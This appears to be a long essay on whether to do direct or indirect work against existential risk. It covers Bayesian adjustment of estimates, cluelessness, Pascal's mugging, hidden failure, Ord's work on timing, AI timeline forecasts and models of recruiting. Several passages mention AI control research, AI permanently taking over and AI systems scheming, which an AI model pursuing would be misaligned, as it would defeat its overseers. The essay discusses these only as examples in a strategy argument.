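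Clancy estimates the likely improvement from ordinary medical progress. Global life expectancy was 72.8 years in 2019 and had been rising by about 0.34 years annually. He credits science with 56% of that gain, or 0.19 years, which corresponds to a 0.26% fall in the death rate. If a year of science reduced extinction risk by the same proportion, it would achieve about an eighth of the reduction needed.

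That comparison may be unfair to science, because researchers respond strongly to emergencies. Soon after Covid-19 appeared, about 5% of new scientific papers were about it, and the number of clinical trials was large even for such a deadly disease. An engineered pandemic that most people survived might prompt a similar effort against the next one. But this would help only if humanity survives the first one and the defences work against a virus designed to defeat them.

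#### Could faster science end the danger sooner?

The 2% calculation assumes that ordinary science can't end the time of perils. If it can, for instance through better vaccines and detection, faster science brings forward both the start and the end of the danger. The period might then be no longer than before, or even shorter. The tournament provides some support for this. Clancy infers from the specialists' answers that the annual chance of an engineered pandemic killing more than 1% of humanity will rise to 0.41% between 2030 and 2050, and then fall to 0.13%. The forecasters didn't say how much of the fall they attributed to science.

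He thinks there is about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk. He reaches this figure by multiplying three probabilities:

- a 25% chance that the specialists are right about the danger;
- a 50% chance that the necessary discoveries haven't already been made;
- a 50% chance that faster science can't get humanity through the danger sooner.

He gives the specialists only 25% partly because the forecasters who best predicted other people's answers tended to expect less danger. He also noticed that people who were more worried about AI gave higher probabilities for asteroid strikes and volcanic eruptions, which suggests they were pessimistic in general.

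A 6% chance of harm can still outweigh the benefits of faster science if the harm is large enough. In the bad case, each year of acceleration adds a 1 in 4,375 chance of losing the future. Six per cent of that is about 1 in 70,000, which would outweigh the benefits if the future is worth more than roughly 2,000 years of today's wellbeing. The same probabilities also give about a 6% chance that the specialists are right and faster science helps humanity escape the danger, which could cancel or exceed the loss. Whether acceleration is good or bad overall therefore depends on which of these two effects is larger, which the model doesn't determine.

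Clancy declines to multiply the probabilities by the value of the future, because he distrusts models so far from historical experience. He recommends pursuing faster science and safer technology as separate goals, with exceptions for unusually dangerous research. This makes sense for a government that also wants its citizens to be healthier and richer. A donor who only wants to reduce existential risk has little reason to fund faster science in general, and could instead fund vaccines and ways to detect new diseases.

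## Long chains, unforeseen effects and small probabilities

Someone who shares Clancy's distrust of models could also doubt the estimate, in the invented example, that the guide to laboratory safety was worth 1.6 units. The probabilities behind that estimate were guesses, and the list of paths may have left out the most important ones. Other calculations depend almost entirely on a single path that will probably never happen.

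### Adjusting a rough estimate

Charities that do an enormous amount of good are rare, so a rough estimate that a charity does that much good is probably too high. Karnofsky (2011) made this argument at GiveWell, the charity evaluator he had co-founded, in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)*. He treated an estimate as an unreliable measurement and combined it with a prior, which is someone's view, before seeing the estimate, of how good such actions usually are.

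Suppose that the prior is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero, and that estimates also follow a bell curve around the true value. The adjusted estimate is then

estimate × prior variance / (prior variance + error variance).

The prior variance describes how much the true values of different actions vary, and the error variance describes how far estimates tend to miss.

Suppose the prior variance is 1. The guide's estimate of 1.6 units depends on many guesses, so suppose its error variance is 3. The estimate then shrinks to 1.6 × 1/4 = 0.4. The estimate for a year of repairs is 1.0 with an error variance of 0.5, so it shrinks only to 1.0 × 1/1.5 = 0.67. The repairs are now the better choice. The guide would stay ahead only if its error variance were below 1.4.

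Karnofsky extended the idea in a second post, using calculations by Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Karnofsky assumed that larger estimates have proportionally larger errors. If the typical error is as large as the estimate, an estimate of 1 shrinks to 0.5, an estimate of 2 to 0.4, and an estimate of 10 to 0.1, so beyond a certain point the expected value falls as the estimate rises.

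#### How much depends on the prior

Kaas (2013) replied on the discussion site LessWrong in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, paid for his work and had an obvious interest in the answer. His main objection is that a normal prior makes very large effects practically impossible before anyone looks at the evidence. Under such a prior, a value ten standard deviations above the mean is about 10²² times less likely than an average one. Yet vaccination in poor countries seems to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones.

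Kaas tries a prior that allows for more extreme values. Under it, one project in 1,000 saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. Finding a one-in-a-million project is easier than it sounds, because most of the million are not trying to save as many lives as possible and are easy to rule out. Evidence can overcome very long odds. The odds against a given passer-by in a foreign city being your friend are perhaps billions to one, but if you meet her there, you recognise her almost at once.

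The comparison between 1.6 and 1 depends on the prior's mean and spread. The likelihood of extreme values hardly matters, because neither number is extreme. When the prior's mean isn't zero, the adjustment pulls estimates towards that mean rather than towards zero. The error variances in this table are the same as before.

| Prior for both actions | Guide after adjustment | Repairs after adjustment |
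|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, variance 1 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Mean 0, variance 9 | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| Mean 1, variance 1 | 1.15 | 1.00 |

Someone should choose the repairs if they believe that most projects achieve nothing, and the guide if they believe that a typical project is about as good as a year of repairs. A record of how similar projects turned out would help settle the matter, but nobody has kept one for most indirect work.

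The adjustment can also penalise a long chain twice. If a planner has already lowered her probabilities because such chains usually fail, her estimate includes the prior, and Kaas warns against applying it again. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* argues instead that people should hesitate more over an action when they are less sure of the reasoning behind it, even if they have already adjusted its probability. The extra hesitation seems unnecessary if the adjustment was large enough, though in practice it may not have been.

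Better evidence reduces the error variance only if it covers the steps that are in doubt. A survey could show exactly how many laboratories have read the guide but not whether a regulator will ever use it.

#### Does the prior favour direct work?

Karnofsky answered in the comments that he had never meant to rule out charities that work on existential risk. He wanted them to make a strong case that their work would have an effect, instead of relying on the size of the stakes, and Kaas agreed.

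Beckstead commented that the prior should cover all the ripple effects of an action. Ordinary good deeds might then affect the far future too, and targeted work on existential risk would not necessarily be many orders of magnitude better. In reply, Kaas considered a prior over the percentage of existential risk that one dollar removes. He weakly guessed that such a model would favour direct over "semi-direct" work, and strongly guessed that it would favour direct over indirect work. He thought that few people were working on the main causes of the risk and that they often worked carelessly, so a careful person could probably find easy improvements.

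He called this argument vague and sketchy. It also depends on the risk being neglected, rather than on errors in estimates, so it is weaker for AI now that over a thousand people work on AI safety. It still holds for a risk that almost nobody is working on, though somebody has to recruit the first people to do so.

### Effects that nobody foresees

Shrinking an estimate corrects for random errors in its size, but it doesn't help if the planner has overlooked an effect larger than all those she counted.

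Direct work also has unforeseen effects. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The paralysis argument*, give the example of driving to the supermarket. The drive slightly delays other people, some of whom may conceive a child that day. A delay of a few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg, so that a different person is born. That person will cause some road accidents and prevent others. An engineer who drives to a laboratory to repair its equipment changes the future in the same way.

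Greaves calls this simple cluelessness, and we can ignore such effects, as with the stranger on the kerb. In complex cluelessness, we have some reason to think that one act's unforeseen effects will tend to be better, some reason to think that the other's will, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. For example, safer laboratories should have fewer accidents, but ministers who think that laboratories are safe may permit more dangerous experiments. These two effects need not be the same size.

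#### The argument from unawareness

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues that our ignorance goes deeper, because we are unaware of much of what our actions could cause. Some outcomes have never occurred to anybody. Others have names, such as "AI takes over", but each name covers futures so different that we can't give them a single value. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. To prefer one action to another for the sake of everyone it affects, we need some reason to expect that we would give it a higher expected value if we could add up all the consequences.
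2. If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no such reason.
3. Our understanding of how any action affects the whole future is that coarse.
4. So an impartial concern for consequences doesn't justify preferring any action to any other.

This does not favour doing nothing, because the consequences of doing nothing are just as obscure. Other reasons for acting, such as honesty and compassion, still apply.

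*Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) uses the example of research on AI control, meaning methods of preventing an AI system from doing harm even if it has bad goals. DiGiovanni supposes that such research could lower the chance of AI permanently taking over by as much as 2 percentage points or raise it by as much as 1. It might work as intended, but it might also make AI companies complacent or help them build more powerful systems. He made the numbers up, because he thinks nobody has grounds for choosing a narrower range. Control research is direct work, so direct work can have this problem too.

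Under his rule for comparing actions, a planner considers every set of probabilities that seems reasonable, rather than choosing a single set. One action counts as better than another only if it has a higher expected value under all of them.

This rule still allows some comparisons between direct and indirect work. Suppose the repairs and the guide would make the same laboratories safer, and that the ministers' reaction to safer laboratories could be worth anything from −3 to +3 units. Without this reaction, the repairs are worth 1 unit and the guide 1.6. With it, the repairs could be worth anything from −2 to 4 units, and the guide anything from −1.4 to 4.6. Neither is clearly better than doing nothing, but the guide is always 0.6 units better than the repairs, because the unknown effect is the same for both.

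The guide may also have unknown effects of its own. If these could be worth anything from −1 to +1, its advantage over the repairs could be anything from −0.4 to 1.6, and the rule no longer ranks the two. Direct action therefore has a limited advantage here. It shares the unknown effects of reducing the risk, but usually has fewer steps in which something unexpected can happen.

#### Replies to the argument

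DiGiovanni disputes the common reply that unknown effects cancel out because they are as likely to be good as bad, arguing that not knowing the direction of an effect doesn't make both directions exactly equally likely. When a planner discovers a new way her project could backfire, she should also change her view of what else she may have missed, and she can no longer assume that the unknown effects balance exactly.

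That seems right, but she could revise her best guess instead of giving up on comparing the actions. In August, EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) gathered replies to DiGiovanni, including Michael Dickens's defence of best guesses and two criticisms of the rule that an action must be better under every reasonable set of probabilities.

Ngo objects that we are not clueless about everyday decisions, even though they also involve crude models and unforeseen consequences. DiGiovanni replies that we can trust our judgement when we understand how an action works and have succeeded in similar cases. He thinks neither condition holds for effects on the whole future.

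Both conditions can hold for a narrower aim. Engineers understand why a broken air filter lets viruses escape, and they have a long record of repairing filters. Someone who wants fewer escapes over the next twenty years can therefore rank many actions with some confidence. DiGiovanni's argument is much stronger against the further claim that fewer escapes will make the whole future better. Anyone who has decided to reduce existential risk has accepted a similar claim, whether they work on it directly or indirectly.

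### When the sum rests on a tiny probability

Suppose that a year spent campaigning for an obscure treaty has a one-in-a-million chance of reducing risk by 1.6 million units. Its expected value is 1.6 units, the same as the guide's in the original example. But the guide has a 53% chance of achieving something if its paths are independent, while the campaign will almost certainly achieve nothing.

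Many people distrust the second kind of sum because of a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises in return to use magical powers to help an enormous number of people. However unlikely you think this is, he can name a number large enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who invented the name, considers this reasoning a fallacy. In a comment on Kaas's post, he wrote that people working on existential risk should not argue from tiny probabilities of large effects, because some interventions have at least a moderate chance of working.

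No action can remove more than the whole of a risk, whereas Pascal's mugger can keep raising his offer. If the total risk is 10% and a year of direct work lowers it by a millionth of a percentage point, removing all of it would be worth 10 million years of direct work. A path with a one-in-a-billion chance of success then has an expected value of at most 0.01 years of direct work. The value of the future has no such limit, but it cancels out of this comparison because it scales the value of both options equally.

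#### Ignoring tiny probabilities

One response is to ignore every probability below some threshold, such as one in 10,000. This makes the treaty campaign worth nothing, but the guide keeps all of its 1.6 units because even its least likely path has a 2% chance. A threshold therefore rules out indirect action that depends on a single remote path, but not action that has several modestly likely ones.

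Suppose that a different guide could prevent a serious accident at any of 5,000 laboratories, with an independent chance of one in 20,000 at each. The chance that it prevents at least one accident is 22%. The planner should apply the threshold to this overall chance, because if she applied it to each laboratory separately, she would ignore every chance and give the guide no value.

Direct work can fall below the threshold too, because one person's year of work is very unlikely to determine whether a catastrophe happens. Kaas compares this to political campaigns and medical research, in which many people work toward one large outcome and each has only a small effect on it. He sees nothing strange about joining such an effort, which would be a gamble on a tiny probability only if the whole effort depended on something very unlikely. By this test, the treaty campaign is worth joining if a thousand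 campaigners would have a reasonable chance of success, but not if they too would almost certainly fail.

A threshold can also rule out sensible projects. Asteroids as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hit the Earth about once every hundred million years, so the chance of an impact in any given century is about one in a million. According to Kaas, astronomers spent roughly $100 million establishing that no impact on this scale was imminent. Applying the threshold strictly would have ruled out that search.

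The asteroid's probability comes from evidence of past impacts, though, while the treaty's is a guess that could easily be a thousand times too high. It seems better to distrust small probabilities that nobody can check than to ignore all small probabilities.

### Hidden failure

The guide's author might see thousands of downloads, receive invitations to speak, and conclude that her work was going well. But laboratories that followed the guide might stop looking for a danger it left out. People who work on AI safety have called it "hidden failure" when a project has users, citations and funding but has no effect on the risk or makes it worse. Indirect projects are especially prone to this because they can succeed visibly at several early steps and still fail at the last. Studying a project beforehand can reveal some of these harms, but only those somebody thinks to look for.

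A claim circulating on the EA Forum is that even Karnofsky puts the chance that his actions are making things worse at 49%. It traces back to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, after he had joined Anthropic. Wiblin asked whether anyone could be 60% confident that a project would do good, with a 40% chance that it would be neutral or harmful, or whether the odds were more like 51/49. Karnofsky said he tended to think it was "worse than 51/49", with the chance of doing good barely above 50%.

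Karnofsky did not give a figure of 49%. The smaller number in Wiblin's question covered projects that made no difference as well as those that did harm. Karnofsky was judging actions by their effects on everyone who will ever exist, and he said that handing out bed nets would also be very close to 50/50 by that standard. He thought 60/40 was more reasonable for people with smaller aims.

Karnofsky gave examples of how work on AI can easily backfire. A researcher might find a promising way to stop AI systems from scheming, and everyone might then abandon another method that would have worked. Policies that concentrate control over AI may make it easier to prevent an AI takeover but also easier for a small group of people to seize power. These examples concern direct work and policy, so they are not a reason to prefer direct action to recruiting or funding.

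Odds close to 50/50 are also a poor guide to expected value, which depends on the size of the effects. An action with a 51% chance of gaining 1 unit and a 49% chance of losing 1 has an expected value of 0.02 units. If the possible gain is 3 units, the expected value is 1.04.

Wiblin found it hard to believe that doubling all the work on AI risk would be only 51% likely to help. Karnofsky agreed that the odds would be better, because individual mistakes partly cancel out. If 10,000 people each have an independent 51% chance of gaining 1 unit and otherwise lose 1, their total effect has about a 98% chance of being good. With 1,000 people, the chance is about 73%. But if they all follow the same plan and it turns out to be wrong, adding more people doesn't improve the odds. A funder or recruiter who supports several different approaches has some protection against this that a researcher pursuing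 one idea lacks.

### Who lists the paths

Mistakes don't cancel out if most of them point in the same direction. People usually list a project's causal paths because they hope to carry it out or want somebody to fund it, so they tend to think of the helpful ones. DiGiovanni suggests a bias towards action may have this effect, though he notes that fear of doing harm could make people notice bad outcomes instead. Our interests, our friends and what we happen to read also influence which possibilities occur to us.

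Suppose that the guide's author has found 80% of its total benefit but only 40% of its total harm. She listed benefits worth 1.6 units and a harm of 0.5, for a net value of 1.1. The true benefits are then 1.6/0.8 = 2 units and the true harms are 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, so the guide is worth 0.75. Because she missed more harm than benefit, she would have chosen the guide over a year of repairs worth 1 unit.

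Karnofsky's formula would not correct this mistake, because it assumes that estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. Estimates of direct work can have the same bias, but there are fewer opportunities for it when the case rests on one or two paths. Somebody arguing for an indirect project can always add another helpful path, which increases the sum.

She could ask two other people to look for harmful paths separately and then compare their lists. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate how many fish live in a lake, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose one reviewer finds six harmful paths, the other finds four, and two appear on both lists. The first reviewer found half the paths on the second reviewer's list, so he has probably found about half of all the harmful paths. That would make about twelve in total, of which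 the two reviewers have found eight. The true number is probably higher if both reviewers come from the same field, because they are likely to miss the same things.

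## When to act directly, and how to divide the work

The choice between writing the guide and repairing the laboratories can also depend on how soon a serious accident will happen. If it is ten years away, laboratory staff have time to read the guide, change their routines and train new colleagues. If it is a month away, few people will have read the guide by then, and new air filters would do more good.

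In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) explained how the value of an hour's work depends on when it is done. He found one general reason to wait and four to start early. The reasons to start early apply mostly to indirect work, so he recommended more indirect work over the following decade and more research on specific risks in the decades after that.

### Five factors

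The reason to wait is nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a danger is, the less anyone can tell about its form, its likelihood and the best way to tackle it. Ord imagines someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may learn afterwards that another risk was larger, that a different part of the AI problem mattered more, that ordinary AI researchers would have done her work anyway, or that she should have worked on policy. Nobody could blame her for not knowing these things, but she took a bigger gamble than she needed to.

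Course setting means finding out that a movement is heading in the wrong direction and redirecting it. If a field spends $10 million a year on the wrong risk, discovering this in year two instead of year eight saves $60 million.

Self-improvement is a lasting increase in what a person or organisation can do that takes little upkeep. A degree earned at 22 may be useful for forty years, but the same degree earned at 60 may be useful for only a few. Ord also counts gaining political influence and making an organisation less likely to collapse as self-improvement.

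Growth means using an hour now to get more hours later. Money that earns a few per cent a year will buy about twice as much labour in two or three decades. Recruiting can bring faster growth, and Ord thought that an extra hour of recruiting early on could well lead to a hundred extra hours of work. Growth slows once a movement has reached the people who are easiest to interest. Growing as fast as possible may also be a mistake, since it could change the movement's values or make it fall apart.

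Serial depth is the number of stages that have to follow one another. Builders can't start the tenth storey before the ninth. If a safeguard needs four stages of research that take two years each, somebody must begin eight years before it's needed, and hiring more researchers in year six won't make up for a late start. Ord was least sure about this factor. The examples he knew from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead, and starting early gains nothing if the work is on the wrong problem.

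Arms control may be an example of slow work. In Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord describes how the United States and the Soviet Union proved they had given up some of their nuclear bombers. They sawed the planes in half and pulled the halves apart so that the other side's spy planes could see them. He thinks people find such ideas only after working on a problem for a long time, and complains that many who call an AI treaty impossible to verify have thought about it for less than a day.

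Nearsightedness is less of a problem for money, influence and supporters than for research, because people can use them on whatever turns out to matter. A donor who has saved $1 million can decide later whether to fund guides or vaccines, whereas the guide's author can't redirect her finished work toward a vaccine.

### A tenth and ten times

Ord thought it quite plausible that doing specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of doing it later. He thought it equally plausible that using labour for growth or course setting could produce ten times as much value. Both figures are his judgements, and he wrote that quantitative models might improve on his account.

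Early work can fairly easily be worth less than a tenth as much as later work. Suppose a researcher has a 50% chance of choosing the right risk, a 50% chance of choosing the right approach to it, and a 50% chance of doing something nobody else would have done. If better tools will later halve the time the work takes, her early work is worth a sixteenth as much as later work. If each of the three chances is instead 80% and the tools stay the same, it is worth about half as much, so she has much less reason to wait.

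For recruiting, the factor of ten is a multiplier, so it should count only work that would not have happened otherwise.

Ord made some exceptions for early research. A few specialists may need to start early to find out whether a risk is credible and which parts of it to study. Their work might also win academic respect for the subject and so attract many more researchers. And a movement that stayed abstract for decades would struggle to raise money or keep its members. These exceptions are consistent with his general view because the early research is useful mainly for course setting or growth.

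One commenter on the essay wanted more early research than this, arguing that interesting research attracts people who want to do research, whereas talking about research attracts people who like to talk. The movement might also disband, or its members might lose interest, before the later decades when they planned to act.

Another commenter pointed out that anyone who starts before a field grows will do a larger share of its total work. This early work keeps its full value if the danger arrives before the field has grown, because nobody else would have solved the easy problems in time. If the danger arrives later, starting early hardly changes the total, because whoever solves the easy problems first leaves only hard ones for everybody else.

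### The forecasts have changed

Ord's advice assumed there was a lot of time. He cited a survey of 174 experts by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford. Their median estimate was a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. Among respondents from the 100 leading AI researchers, the median date was 2050. He therefore expected most of the risk from AI to come in 25 to 35 years.

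Growth can achieve a great deal in the 26 years from 2014 to 2040. A movement that grows by 10% a year becomes about 12 times as large in that time, but only about 1.5 times as large in four years.

Ord returned to the subject in March 2026 with *Broad Timelines*, an essay on how to plan without knowing when AI will transform the world. These are some of the forecasts he discusses.

| Forecaster | Event | Median year |
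|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcast host | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person | 2032 |
| Toby Ord | AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the speed of scientific and technological progress | 2038 |
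| Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | 2045 |

The 15-year gap is partly because the two forecasters are predicting different events, but each is also very unsure. Kokotajlo considers 2028 the most likely single year, yet gives only a 27% chance that his event will have happened by then. He gives an 80% chance that it will fall between 2027 and some year after 2050. Ord's 80% range is 3 to 100 years. Ord thinks telling a politician "we don't know" would convey either forecast better than naming a single year.

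He argues that everybody should be this unsure, because well-informed people from several fields still disagree. That seems mostly right, but past forecasts were not equally likely to be too early or too late. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average estimate of the time left until AGI fell over five years from about 50 years to about 5. AI researchers shortened their forecasts by about 30% between 2022 and 2023. This might be a reason to give less weight to the most distant dates. However, Kokotajlo now expects the event he forecasts to come later than he did in 2023.

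### Planning for more than one date

When a forecast covers a broad range of dates, planners should prepare for both early and late ones rather than pick whichever is convenient. Ord compares a minister for AI to the mayor of a town near a volcano. Some experts tell the mayor that it could erupt within a year, and others that it will take ten years or more. She needs an evacuation plan now, because there may be no time to build anything. But she should also start on earthworks to divert the lava, because she may have ten years, which could be enough time to finish them.

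Quick projects deserve somewhat more effort than the probability of AI arriving early would suggest, because that is when society would be least prepared. Ord believes governments do far too little to prepare for an early arrival, but he suspects that some people who already work on AI safety focus on it too much, betting on an early date instead of just guarding against it.

Toby Ord's example of a slow project is a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He thinks there is about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years, so a new book would keep 80% of the value it would have if he were sure to finish in time. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, recorded in July 2026, he conceded that a five-year project might lose as much as 50% of its value.

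A slow project has to be 1.25 times as good as the quick alternative to make up for a 20% loss, and twice as good to make up for a 50% loss. Ord says that some slow projects are 10 or 100 times as good, and that building organisations, movements and new fields can be among them. He co-founded Giving What We Can in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. He also remembers when "AI governance" was an unfamiliar phrase that one of his colleagues used, and the field now has hundreds of practitioners.

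These examples show that slow projects can do very well, but they are all successes, and someone choosing a project now can't know whether hers will succeed. Ord guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after she accounts for the chance that AI arrives first.

He also gives a reason for direct work now that would have surprised some readers of his 2014 essay. AI safety and governance will probably be less neglected later, so an hour of direct work is worth more today, and in some cases this matters more than the chance of finishing too late. This argument depends on a guess about how crowded the field will become. If thousands of people join it in 2030, they may do in a month what would take a small team a year now.

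Nearsightedness is still a problem for anyone planning for a later date. By 2035, different companies may lead the industry, China may have built a strong chip industry of its own, and unemployment may have made voters much more eager to regulate AI. Ord recommends being less enthusiastic about plans that depend on today's companies and politicians. A proposal written to please one president's advisers may be useless under the next president, while general research on how to verify a treaty would probably stay useful for longer.

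### Was the 2014 advice right?

In January 2026 Toby Tremlett, who curates posts on the EA Forum, drew readers back to Ord's 2014 essay and asked whether the movement had used its resources well since. He also polled them on whether the movement should have invested more in community growth over the last decade, at the expense of research.

One voter, Mjreard, thought that the movement still had too little talent and power for the problems it faced, and that it had several times taken people and money away from projects that were growing well. Ulf Graf suggested working with the School for Moral Ambition, which had persuaded Harvard students to consider meaningful careers instead of highly paid ones. Clara Torres Latorre wrote that she based her answer largely on her belief that people who expect AI risk soon have too much influence on the discussion.

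These comments are opinions about what would have happened, and the poll's wording makes them harder to use. Ord wanted early course setting, much of which is research. Someone who thought the movement had done too much technical research and too little strategy research would have had no good way to answer the poll.

History better supports the idea of nearsightedness. The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, did not exist until 2017, so a safety researcher in 2014 could not have studied the kind of system that now causes most of the concern, although some of her general ideas might still have been useful. The growth Ord hoped for also happened, at least in AI safety, but it is hard to say how much of it recruiters caused.

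The advice was also lucky, because if dangerous AI had arrived in 2020, the field would have been very small and would have spent much of its time preparing to grow. Ord recommended emphasizing indirect work for "the next decade", which ended in 2024, so anyone who still cites the essay as a reason to recruit needs a new argument.

### What a recruit is worth

Suppose a researcher gives up one year of direct work to recruit somebody. The recruit trains for two years and then adds half a person-year of direct work each year, because there was a 50% chance that she would have joined the field anyway. If the danger comes at the end of year N, counting from the start of her training, she has added 0.5 × (N − 2) person-years.

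| Danger comes at the end of | Work the recruit has added | Work the researcher gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Year 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Year 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Year 10 | 4 | 1 |

The researcher does not know the date. If she thinks there is a 30% chance it is year 3 and a 70% chance it is year 10, the recruit's expected contribution is (0.3 × 0.5) + (0.7 × 4) = 2.95 person-years. Recruiting remains better unless the chance of year 3 is above about 86%.

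Work may be worth more if the danger comes early, because fewer people will have had time to prepare. At 30%, the researcher should do direct work instead only if a year of work is worth at least 14 times as much in the early case as in the late one. That is a large factor, but someone could believe it if they think almost nothing would otherwise be ready by year 3.

Training length matters a lot when time is short. A lawyer or engineer who needs only six months to become useful would add 1.25 person-years by the end of year 3, and recruiting her would be worthwhile in all three rows.

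### Will AI overtake new recruits?

A recruit may stop being useful before any catastrophe happens. A commenter on Bergal's post about field-building guessed that perhaps half of the people who start AI safety work in the next year will always be worse at AI research than the best AI systems. The commenter expected AI to outperform top human experts in 2028, and would already put less effort into the earliest stages of recruiting.

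If half of all recruits never contribute anything, the average recruit adds 2 person-years instead of 4 if the danger comes in year 10, which is still more than the researcher gave up. But if AI replaces all recruits at the end of year 4, the average recruit adds only 1 person-year, or 0.5 if half never contribute. These last two figures would be the same even if the catastrophe were decades away, because only the years in which people can still contribute count.

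One reply was that most people in AI safety do little of their good through research, and do more by, for instance, helping others understand what is happening or helping companies and governments coordinate. The argument's defender accepted that the argument applies much less to policy and communication. But a beginner who can't help with research may also find it harder to get a mentor, because working with her doesn't advance the mentor's own project.

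Another reply was that talented recruits will learn faster with AI and don't need five years of research experience to be useful. That may be true for a while. The defender answered that people will increasingly spend their time managing AI agents, and that someone who knows too little about AI safety could soon lose even the job of managing agents to another AI.

The most practical reply was that in many cases less than a year passes between somebody getting involved and doing useful work, even among university students. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes how Max Nadeau went to a retreat expecting to spend three days in the San Francisco area. Somebody there offered him a job teaching a machine-learning course, with three weeks to learn the material. He stayed for six weeks, and the job led to an internship at Redwood Research. He had already learned practical skills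 at college, so his case is little evidence of how quickly complete beginners can progress.

Together, the replies justify recruiting people who already have most of the skills they need, or who will work on policy and communication. They give much weaker support to programmes aimed at school pupils, who may be five or more years from their first job.

### From one person to a community

A calculation about one recruit can mislead a community if everyone in it acts on the same answer. If everyone supports direct work and nobody does any, their support achieves nothing because there is no direct work to multiply.

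A simple model shows how a community might divide its work. There are 100 people and two periods. In the first period, a share *s* of them recruit and the rest do direct work. There is a probability *P* that the danger holds off long enough for a second period, in which everyone does direct work, including 100√*s* new recruits. The expected amount of direct work is

100(1 − s) + P(100 + 100√s).

The square root represents diminishing returns, because the most interested people join first. Four recruiters bring in 20 people, 16 bring in 40, and 100 bring in only 100.

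| Share who recruit | New recruits | Expected work if P = 0.8 | Expected work if P = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 180 | 140 |
| 4% | 20 | 192 | **144** |
| 16% | 40 | **196** | 140 |
| 50% | 71 | 187 | 118 |
| 100% | 100 | 160 | 80 |

The best share of recruiters is the one at which an extra person would achieve as much in either role. One more recruiter brings in about 1/(2√*s*) people, each of whom does *P* units of expected work, while one more direct worker does 1 unit in the first period. These are equal when *P*/(2√*s*) = 1, so the best share is (*P*/2)². Halving the chance of a second period therefore cuts the best share by three quarters, for example from 16% when *P* is 0.8 to 4% when *P* is 0.4.

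When 16% of the community is recruiting, the recruiters have brought in an average of 2.5 people each, but the next recruiter would bring in only 1.25. A community that relied on the average would keep moving people into recruiting long after it should have stopped.

These percentages depend heavily on the length of the second period, so they are not advice. If the second period is twice as long as the first, the best share for recruiting is P², or 64% when *P* is 0.8. If it is three times as long, everyone should recruit in the first period. That is close to the situation Ord thought he was in in 2014, with decades still to come. In 2026, someone who expects AGI within five years should choose a much smaller share for recruiting than someone who expects it in 2045, even if they agree about everything else in the model.

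### The meta trap

The model assumes that recruiters switch to direct work when the second period begins. Jeff Kaufman, speaking at a conference for effective altruists, doubted that a whole movement could do this. He thought a large movement designed for growth could not turn itself into one designed for helping people.

Suppose that *P* is 0.8 and the second period is three times as long as the first. If everyone recruits and then switches to direct work, the community does 480 units of expected work. If nobody recruits, it does 340. But if everyone recruits and only 60% of the enlarged movement switches, it does 288, less than if nobody had recruited.

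Peter Wildeford (formerly Hurford) had the same worry. In *EA risks falling into a "meta trap". But we can avoid it* (2015), he warned that a movement can become very good at expanding without helping anyone. As a student, he had joked about a "Club Club" whose members would meet only to discuss how to recruit more members. He could imagine student groups becoming like this if their organisers told every new member that the best thing to do was to start more student groups.

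He didn't think this had happened to effective altruism by 2015, but he worried that each step towards it would look sensible. Abraham Lincoln supposedly said that if he had six hours to chop down a tree, he would spend the first four sharpening his axe. This is good advice when you know how long you have, but people working on existential risk don't, so they can always find a reason to keep preparing.

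Wildeford also thought some people gave to general movement-building to avoid deciding which problem was most important. A donor who can't choose between pandemics and AI may see supporting the whole movement as a safe compromise, but she can't judge whether a recruiter is doing well until she knows what the recruits should be working on.

Good direct work can also be the best form of recruiting. In its early years, GiveWell put little effort into publicity and concentrated on the quality of its research, which attracted many donors, including a large foundation. If this is common, a community that moves its best people out of direct work may get fewer recruits as well as less direct work.

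Stefan Schubert disagreed with much of this in the comments. He thought people were usually biased against indirect work because its effects are harder to see, and noted that economies grew richer as more people moved from producing food to improving how others produced it. He wrote that a movement's need to stop recruiting at some point doesn't determine how much it should recruit now. He accepted that direct work attracts people, but expected a few good examples to be enough to do this.

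He is right that people can know they need to stop eventually without knowing when. In the model, though, the best time to stop depends on *P*, which nobody can observe, and on whether the recruiters can change jobs. Another commenter doubted that the bias Schubert described exists among effective altruists, because they seemed far more excited about indirect projects than about GiveWell's recommended charities.

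#### Keeping some direct work going

Wildeford suggested that people should be more sceptical of a plan the more steps it has, and that more people should have a substantial stake in direct work. He aimed to split his donations equally between indirect projects and GiveWell's top charities, but didn't claim that this was the right split. Kaufman tried to divide his efforts the same way.

Muehlhauser's suggestion of giving $15 a month to strategy work or direct work serves a different purpose, since $180 a year will hardly change any risk. If people fall into the habit of never doing anything direct, a small regular payment might help them maintain a habit of direct action, though a diary reminder would be cheaper if they simply forget.

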